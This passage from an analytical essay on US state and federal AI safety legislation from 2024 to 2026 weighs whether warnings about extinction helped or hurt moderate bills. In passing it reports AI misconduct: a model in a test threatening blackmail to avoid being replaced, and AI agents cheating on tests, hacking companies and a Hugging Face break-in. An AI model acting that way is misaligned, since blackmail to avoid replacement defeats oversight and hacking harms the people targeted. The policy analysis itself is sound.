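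The opponents' letters in the same document hardly touch on this. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to vague requirements, harsh penalties and liability for what other people do with a model. It wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would entrench the biggest companies. Fortune (2024) likewise reported that much of the industry found the bill too burdensome, an objection that, like the others, could also be made to a bill to prevent fraud.

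Some people apparently thought SB 1047 was stricter than it was. The committee's staff complained of "misconception" and explained that the bill created no licensing system and banned no models above a given size. This would be consistent with assimilation, in which legislators and companies see an audit bill as the ban that some of its supporters wanted. But the drafting was also to blame. In the version that reached the committee, companies could avoid most duties by determining, before they trained a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce replied that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". The Chamber read the bill as a ban because of its text, regardless of what its sponsors believed. The committee removed the clause.

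### Why one failed and the other passed

The legislature treated the two bills almost identically. According to Bustamante's summary of SB 1047's history in a European legal newsletter, California's Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 and approved the amended version by 30 to 9. SB 53 first passed the Senate by 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8. Opposition rose by eight votes each time, even though Wiener had made concessions to industry before both final votes. If the association with extinction had frightened senators, SB 1047 should have lost more of them than SB 53, which was a disclosure bill. The outcomes differed because of a decision the governor made alone, which limits how much anyone can learn from the difference.

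In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

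Yet Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and applies regardless of where a model is used. His objections to SB 1047's scope may have been sincere, since a narrow scope matters less when the rules are light, but they can't have been decisive by themselves.

There is some evidence for framing as an explanation. In the same message, Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI. He evidently found it easier to approve laws about dangers that people could already see. But those laws also differed from SB 1047 in what they required and which companies they covered, so they don't show that he would have signed it if its sponsors had talked about deepfakes.

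The changes in 2025 weaken the case that framing made the difference. The committee's analysis of SB 53 no longer began with extinction, and CAIS's political arm was no longer a sponsor. But the analysis still quoted the CAIS letter and discussed loss of control more than the previous year's analysis had. SB 1047's other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists several groups worried about rogue AI among the supporters. Newsom signed SB 53 although it had much the same supporters as SB 1047 and a plainer statement of the fear of rogue AI.

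The duties on companies changed much more. Even after SB 53 cleared the committee 10–0, Wiener dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Industry opposition also weakened. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 1047 outright and thanked Newsom for vetoing it (CalChamber, 2024), but it opposed SB 53 only unless it was amended. The lighter duties probably caused much of this weakening, so it makes little sense to treat the two as rival explanations.

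Newsom had also commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The report, published in June 2025, discussed disclosure, incident reports and independent evaluations. The final law cites it in its findings, which are reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The report gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for and let him sign a law without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. But he chose to commission it, which suggests that he already wanted some kind of law. Although the experts took independent evaluation seriously, the audits were still dropped from the bill, so the companies seem to have had more influence than the experts on that point.

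There was also new evidence about AI. The 2025 analysis describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models, told that an engineer was about to replace it, indicated that it would blackmail him. Supporters of SB 1047 did not have this evidence. Lighter duties look like the main reason for the different result, and the report seems to have helped. Framing looks like a minor factor, though two bills and one governor are too few cases to rule it out.

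### Soares and the friend who helped draft the bill

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls advising SB 1047's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for enforceable rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill told him this advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a more diluted one might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson from remarks by Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and by JD Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new ones. He thought these remarks showed that politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry because nobody had told them what it was for.

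Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on the California bill. Governor Newsom, who made the final decision, accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and vetoed the bill anyway. A more frightening argument might have swayed him more, but it would have addressed a point he had already conceded.

Soares also understates the bill when he says that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". The final text let the state sue a company for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. He is right that the legislature weakened the bill, since Wiener removed a new regulatory division and the penalty for perjury in August 2024. But in June the Assembly committee had strengthened it by making audits mandatory and replacing a vague instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition. Politicians would have had to overlook these provisions to find the bill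 suspiciously weak.

The friend's prediction was more accurate, since a diluted bill became law a few months after Soares published the essay. This supports the friend's view on how much to ask for, but it is little evidence about whether to mention extinction, because no one has presented the same governor with both SB 1047's requirements and an open argument about extinction. The friend has since wavered a little because the endorsements for Soares's book were better than expected, but added that success with bluntness in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. Soares admits that he and the friend each read the veto as confirming what they already thought.

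### New York and Illinois go further

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose lead sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The act built on SB 53, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, written when RAISE was still a bill, describes the bill's standard of harm as narrower than California's because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Under that standard, a developer could more easily argue that a disaster was not covered, particularly if it began with a model doing something nobody expected.

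Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen. According to the same press release, the law is the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

A requirement that California had dropped to placate opponents became law in Illinois the following year. Simon Lermen worries, in his parable of the cave, that a moderate measure takes the place of a stronger one. California's SB 53 did not prevent a stronger law in Illinois, and it may have made one easier to pass by giving legislators a text to build on. But this is only one case, it involves two states, and AI systems were behaving more alarmingly by the time Illinois acted. People who fear that moderate laws lead to stricter ones can cite the same case. They can also cite SB 53's findings, in which the California legislature wrote that smaller developers may one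 day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### The "doomer" label

Opponents of these laws have increasingly attacked their supporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from spring 2026, reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that favour Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After the attack on Sam Altman's house, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed incendiary talk from doomers.

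The label works by association. Wealthy donors to AI safety, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype's Jaan Tallinn, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Their money helped people get jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. An opponent who knows this can tell a legislator that an aide who proposes audits belongs to a network that expects the apocalypse. Leicht had warned that shared funders could be used this way, and SB 1047 made this easy because CAIS's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors.

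Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability. She says the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it. She thinks civil rights suffer as a result. Her account is testimony to a negative flank effect from someone who campaigns on present harms, but it is based on what she has seen in her own field, which industry money polarises as well.

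However, the "doomer" label hasn't kept away respectable allies, or even allies who disagree sharply with each other. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications boasted that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. Many such allies don't share the movement's worst fears. Sacks also credits doomers with turning consumers against a whole industry, which is an odd complaint if he thinks they are easy to dismiss.

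### Eight million dollars against Alex Bores

The largest electoral test of these attacks so far came in June 2026, when Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat representing part of Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, spent about $8 million against him, a third of what it had spent in that election cycle. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the committee's donors.

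The committee attacked Bores because of his AI law, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). But a committee that wants to punish a candidate for regulating AI will use whatever its polling shows voters dislike about him, which may have nothing to do with AI. Only an advertisement that called Bores a doomer, or an ally of doomers, would test whether the label loses votes.

Public First Action, a committee linked to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting Bores, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Fortune (2026) reports that AI groups spent $19 million in total supporting him and $8 million opposing him. He still lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. The Information puts the margin at 5,000 votes.

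The two leading candidates agreed on AI regulation, the issue that had attracted the money, and Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI bill. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected regulation. Lasher also had the advantage of being a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who chose him as successor. He campaigned on his long experience in government, according to another article in Fortune (2026). A committee backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him, which, together with the $8 million spent against Bores, made spending on the two sides nearly equal.

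In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". He left catastrophe off that list, and he treated Anthropic's support for Bores as another company's attempt to buy a seat. If the movement's money hurt Bores in that district, the reason may be that it came from an AI company, regardless of what its donors believed about extinction.

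The committee can still count the result as a win, since it presumably aimed to make other legislators hesitate to write such a law. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that candidates would be intimidated, and noted that industry-backed spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Protesters are usually expected to draw this kind of attention to an issue, but here their opponents' spending did so. More attention could well help a testing bill that most people support when asked.

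### Would the industry have found another argument?

Most of the record looks like ordinary lobbying. Companies and trade groups fought SB 1047 over liability and cost, and several of the same groups fought SB 53 after Wiener had removed most of the liability. Leading the Future targeted the author of a law modelled on SB 53. In each case opponents had a financial reason to resist and many arguments that did not depend on views about extinction, such as the Chamber of Commerce's concern about startups.

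Lobbyists would have opposed the bills anyway, but the doomer label may still have made their opposition more persuasive, especially to Republicans in Washington, who have less reason than a Manhattan Democrat to give the sponsors the benefit of the doubt. These four cases don't show whether it did. An experiment could test this by showing people the same audit bill and telling some that it would eliminate jobs and others that doomers wrote it. If the second attack did no more damage than the first, moderates could stop worrying about being associated with doomers. So far, the cases give moderates little reason to think the association has kept any of their bills from becoming law, and SB 1047 is the only plausible exception.

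### A "warning shot"

On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of the three state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They said that reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and tricking people into installing malicious software "should serve as a warning shot to us all". The press release singled out the Hugging Face break-in and noted that OpenAI had just unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability that the company classes as "critical".

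The five legislators asked AI companies to agree immediately on a common pace of development that outside parties could verify, and to keep to it until progress on safety has overtaken progress on capability. They said such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their own laws don't require it. SB 53 requires companies to describe their risks, and Illinois also provides for auditors, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

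The legislators' request falls between a moderate proposal and a radical demand. Making the pace of development depend on proof of safety resembles the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the legislators asked the companies for an agreement rather than asking Congress for a prohibition. They said they approached the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and they insisted that a pact would not replace laws. That caution is sensible, because voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter rules in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

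Accounts of radical flanks usually treat the moderates' position as fixed, but here it changed. Wiener had moved from guardrails to disclosure to get a law signed, and within a year of the signing he was asking for a slower race. The statement attributes this change to the incidents and doesn't mention campaigners or extinction. A company lobbyist is unlikely to care about that distinction, and the next time a legislator is told that a disclosure bill is only about disclosure, the lobbyist can cite the statement and who signed it to argue otherwise.

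## Bioweapons warnings and proposed bans in the US Congress

Congress has not passed laws on frontier AI comparable to the states', so comparing ways of framing AI risk at the federal level means relying mostly on bills, executive policies and voluntary promises. The heads of the leading AI companies have jointly backed a warning about bioweapons, but the law they asked for would regulate the sale of DNA.

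### A letter that united rivals

On 4 June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Scientists buy this genetic material online for basic research and vaccine development, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. Under the proposal, suppliers would have to check each order for dangerous sequences, confirm that the customer is legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. Companies that make DNA-printing machines would also have to check requests and customers.

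NSCEB (2026), a national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. Meta's chief AI officer signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. So did executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA and would have to obey the new rules. OpenAI and Meta have backed political committees that deride AI safety advocates as doomers, yet leaders of both companies signed alongside Amodei.

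They could do so partly because the letter did not require them to agree about AI. The letter describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and states that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI". The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress. Josh Wentzel, who works for the foundation, called the request "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

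The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) already contained most of what the signatories wanted. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the bill on 29 January, and the Senate had referred it to its Commerce Committee. It would give the commerce secretary a year to write screening rules. Auditors would check suppliers' compliance, partly by testing them at random intervals, and a court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000.

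Senators Cotton and Klobuchar's bill applies audits, adversarial tests and penalties only to companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it. Advocates of AI oversight want much the same tools for AI developers. The bill's text never mentions artificial intelligence, but Klobuchar gave bioweapons as a reason for the bill in a statement from Cotton's office.

### How a frame selects its remedy

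Screening by DNA suppliers works whether an attacker gets advice from a textbook or from a freely available model that no American regulator can recall, because the attacker would still need the DNA. But an AI company could comply fully with a screening law and still release a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. The letter is therefore not evidence that bioweapons warnings make AI companies accept rules for themselves, and an advocate for the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill can't count the letter's signatories as supporters of that bill.

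In theory, testing AI models is an obvious response to the danger of bioweapons. The company heads instead chose universal DNA screening, whose costs fall mainly on other companies. Their interests may explain that choice just as well as the frame does, because others have started from the same danger and reached different conclusions. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends both universal DNA screening and licensed auditors to enforce safeguards on frontier models. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, went further and included a bioweapon among the dangers that would justify a pause on AI models and data centres even at a 5% chance.

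The way a danger is framed seems to set the range of plausible remedies, and the people using that framing choose among them. A biological attack has several stages, so a government can intervene at the AI model, the DNA order, the laboratory or the first signs of an outbreak. Only intervening at the model has to burden an AI developer. If the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, it is much harder to think of a remedy that doesn't burden the developer. This may be why rivals found it easier to agree on bioweapons, and why their agreement is less useful to someone who wants models tested.

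Even this agreement had not produced a screening law by mid-November. On 21 July the House passed a separate bill, listed in BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, but it only supports voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". On 31 August, members of both parties introduced a House bill on DNA synthesis security, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). By 12 November the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, hoped that sponsors would merge this bill with Cotton and Klobuchar's and the next Congress would pass the result.

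The White House acted before Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy of 5 November that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA). Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories and takes full effect only in October 2027.

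It is hard to say how much the company heads contributed. Senator Jon Ossoff quoted their letter when he wrote to the White House science office on 24 June (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026), so it reached the debate. But the November policy carried out an executive order whose deadline had passed 15 months earlier, well before anyone signed the letter. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) attribute the momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. They also list gridlock in Congress as an obstacle.

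Cotton and Klobuchar's bill had sponsors from both parties, addressed a familiar danger and had the support of the companies it would regulate, but it still had not passed more than nine months after they introduced it. Given that gridlock, an AI safety bill's failure to pass in a similar period is little evidence of whether its supporters should have mentioned extinction.

### Early access to AI models

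President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the clearest federal case of bioweapons warnings leading to oversight of AI models. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. The threshold of computing power for reporting was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The order also mentioned cyberattacks and systems that evade human control, so bioweapons were not the only reason for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

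Trump restored a weaker form of government review on 2 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Companies can choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the partners' early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and Newsday quotes the White House describing the models by their cyber abilities. So the main argument for this review was that AI could hack computer systems, and neither bioweapons nor extinction seems to have been decisive.

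An earlier draft would have allowed the government 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off a signing ceremony for the draft on 21 May because he didn't like the text and feared losing America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). He was resisting even a voluntary review months before the warnings and proposed bans of September, so they can't be the original cause of his resistance.

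By September the White House had shared some details of the review with technology companies but not with the public. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to get them. Because outsiders can't inspect the programme, it falls far short of the independent testing that advocates want.

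### Fears of destruction in the House

By the spring, some members of Congress were already raising the possibility of extinction, but without calling for a ban. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and imagined finding in ten years that "the house is on fire".

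Several members' fear of destruction was based on a recent product, Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable of hacking that the company had limited it to selected customers. Others asked about narrower harms, such as AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness. As in the House of Lords, talk of catastrophe did not stop members from discussing present harms.

The most telling reply came from Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank. "I don't think it's going to kill us," he said, before urging the government to "seriously fund AI safety research". In the account from Rep. Min's office, Atkinson supported a modest measure without having to be persuaded about extinction. But the members were not considering a bill, so the roundtable shows their concerns without establishing how they would vote.

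### The Sanders and Casar proposal

In the week of 31 August, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced legislation that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, which they described as programs that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. It would also stop the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders and Casar had not yet introduced the legislation when Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on it the following week.

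The pause is less radical than the ban, which would be permanent. It would end once a regulator and rules were in place, which many moderates also want. Someone could see the pause mainly as a way to make Congress act faster.

Sanders argued for the legislation partly by citing the risk of extinction, writing that people in the industry admit their technology "could threaten the future of humanity". He also arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties with three guests: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The briefing was less partisan than the legislation, whose two named sponsors are both on the left. If Republicans come to think of AI safety as Sanders's cause, that could hurt a testing bill sponsored by Hawley.

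Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and found that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams names no outside client, so the firm may have run the poll for itself. The results came out on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about extinction, so his warning can have had little or no effect on them.

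The 68% combines support for a temporary pause with support for a permanent ban, and some respondents may have wanted only one of the two. The reported figure also doesn't come from a choice between the proposal and milder rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, a conditional ban got only a third as much support when the alternative was mandatory safety standards as when the alternative was no regulation. Together, the two polls suggest that most voters would accept a pause over nothing, and that many of them would switch to a moderate bill if Congress offered one.

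### September in the Senate

The dates below put the ban among the other events that could have moved Congress.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their testing bill | Moderate bill |
| July 2026 | An OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face | Incident |
| Week of 31 August | Sanders and Casar announce a pause and a ban | Radical demand |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Extinction warning |
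| 9 September | OpenAI urges Congress to pass mandatory safety rules | Industry lobbying |
| 10 September | News breaks of a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate | Moderate bill |
| 14 September | Trump calls AI's threat to humanity a hoax | Opposition |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote | Moderate bill |
| 29 September | Senate talks stand still; six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary measure |

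The ban was proposed just before a burst of interest in moderate bills, which is the pattern a positive radical flank effect would produce. But the main negotiations, in which Klobuchar was working on a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, seem to have had another motivation. LaCasse reported that sources with knowledge of the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of it. Coxon had written that many colleagues privately feared superhuman AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead safety research at Anthropic, then put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low.

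This is the most direct evidence from Congress that an extinction warning helped a moderate proposal. Cruz had earlier objected that regulation would put America behind China, so taking part in the talks was a real change for him. The warning also came from insiders criticising their own industry, which may have made it harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

The evidence has several limits. The sources are anonymous, and Republicans might find it more comfortable to credit a whistleblower than Bernie Sanders. The timing also suggests that work on the bill began before the resignation. Two days after the resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week, and staff rarely write a complicated bill that fast. The headline of Gold's article the next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety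 talks* (2026), suggests that the negotiators had argued about it before. Coxon may have sped up work that incidents, lobbying or the approaching election had started.

Solender (2026) writes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that "doomsday warnings" also renewed attention to other existing proposals that week, including a bill by Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in AI systems and a broader bill by Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. These members had started work on their proposals before the warnings, so the warnings would have raised the proposals' profile without creating them, as in agenda-setting.

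In their letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal instead cited incidents in which "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites and systems. They wrote that these incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Hawley also planned to have a subcommittee investigate the Hugging Face break-in and sent Altman 16 questions about it. The coalition of groups that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September argued that incidents and whistleblowers together made a strong response necessary. Its letter does not mention the Sanders and Casar proposal, even as an outcome that senators could avoid by passing something milder.

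The coalition's membership also suggests that bioweapons are not the only issue that can unite people who usually disagree. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed ARI's letter warning of existential risk alongside Public Citizen and Common Sense Media. Unlike the signers of the June letter, they asked for binding rules on AI developers, but no AI company signed ARI's letter.

### What the negotiators disagreed about

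Senate negotiators considered much stronger measures than a disclosure law. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products and could involve federal courts. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes this as a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators also wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

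That last provision was a problem for some of the people most eager for federal rules. In its letter, the coalition asks Congress to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and warns against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A moderate bill can therefore lose moderate supporters for reasons unrelated to how people describe the danger.

The bill's aims still sounded modest on 19 September, when KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) summarised them as making developers assess serious risks, report them and try to prevent harm. Ten days later the talks had stalled. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up the bill until after the election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as "frustrated by that". Klobuchar's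 other bill, on DNA screening, was waiting in the same committee. She had put her name to warnings about both bioweapons and catastrophic AI, but neither bill had yet become law.

Talk of extinction may have made the Senate's job harder. On 14 September, Trump mocked AI leaders for requesting regulation that could bankrupt them, and in the same post called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". He lumped the request for rules together with the prediction of doom, which is how assimilation works, and this gave Republicans a reason to see any safety bill as a concession to doomers. But Trump had already rejected the longer review period in May, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed burdensome rules with the familiar argument that they would smother innovation. Both would probably have resisted a strong bill even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

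### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax remark, Trump hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia for the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators.

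On paper, the companies had accepted part of what advocates of a moderate bill want. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei said it was only "a start". David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and seemed to regard the matter as closed.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. That account makes sense of Trump's behaviour, because a president who thinks extinction is a hoax can still want AI companies to stop hacking other people's computers, especially if they will promise to without a law. It also means that advocates should be slow to credit the accord to extinction warnings or to the proposed ban.

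Everett and Gold's article on the stalled Senate talks appeared early on the morning the accord was signed, so the signing didn't cause the stall. The accord could still make the talks harder to restart. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voluntary programmes can weaken support for much stricter rules, and six of the biggest AI companies had now joined one. A senator who was unsure about a duty of care could reasonably ask to wait and see whether the auditors did their job. However, the accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations", and a company that has already hired auditors has less to lose from a law requiring them.

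### What the dates cannot prove

The dates show that Coxon's resignation didn't inspire the Sanders and Casar proposal, which came first, and that their proposal didn't inspire the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which was already a year old. But the dates can't show that the proposed ban made any moderate step easier. The summer's break-ins by AI agents could have made Sanders want a ban, emboldened worried employees to speak out and persuaded cautious senators to negotiate. In that case, the proposed ban would have come shortly before the moderate bills without helping them.

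The sponsors' statements favour this explanation over a radical flank effect. In the statements quoted here, the sponsors cite incidents and whistleblowers, and none of them presents a moderate bill as a way to prevent a ban. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because a senator who privately feared Sanders's proposal would have little reason to say so, and the contrast with a ban could make a duty of care seem mild to people who didn't realise the ban had influenced them.

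Bargaining pressure looks the least likely of the possible mechanisms, because it requires legislators to see a ban as a real risk. Trump would probably have vetoed a ban, so it would have needed two-thirds of both chambers, and few senators can have expected that. The companies may have been worried about a ban under a later Congress or president. But the more immediate threat to them in September was the Senate's duty of care, which included a power to block models. If bargaining pressure did help produce the accord, the stricter option the companies wanted to avoid may have been the moderates' own bill.

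Better evidence would have to come from inside the negotiations. Drafts from before and after the Sanders and Casar announcement would show whether the bill changed, and staff could say whether anyone used the ban as an argument. Interviews would be more convincing if researchers held them soon, before participants learn which bills passed and misremember having always supported them.
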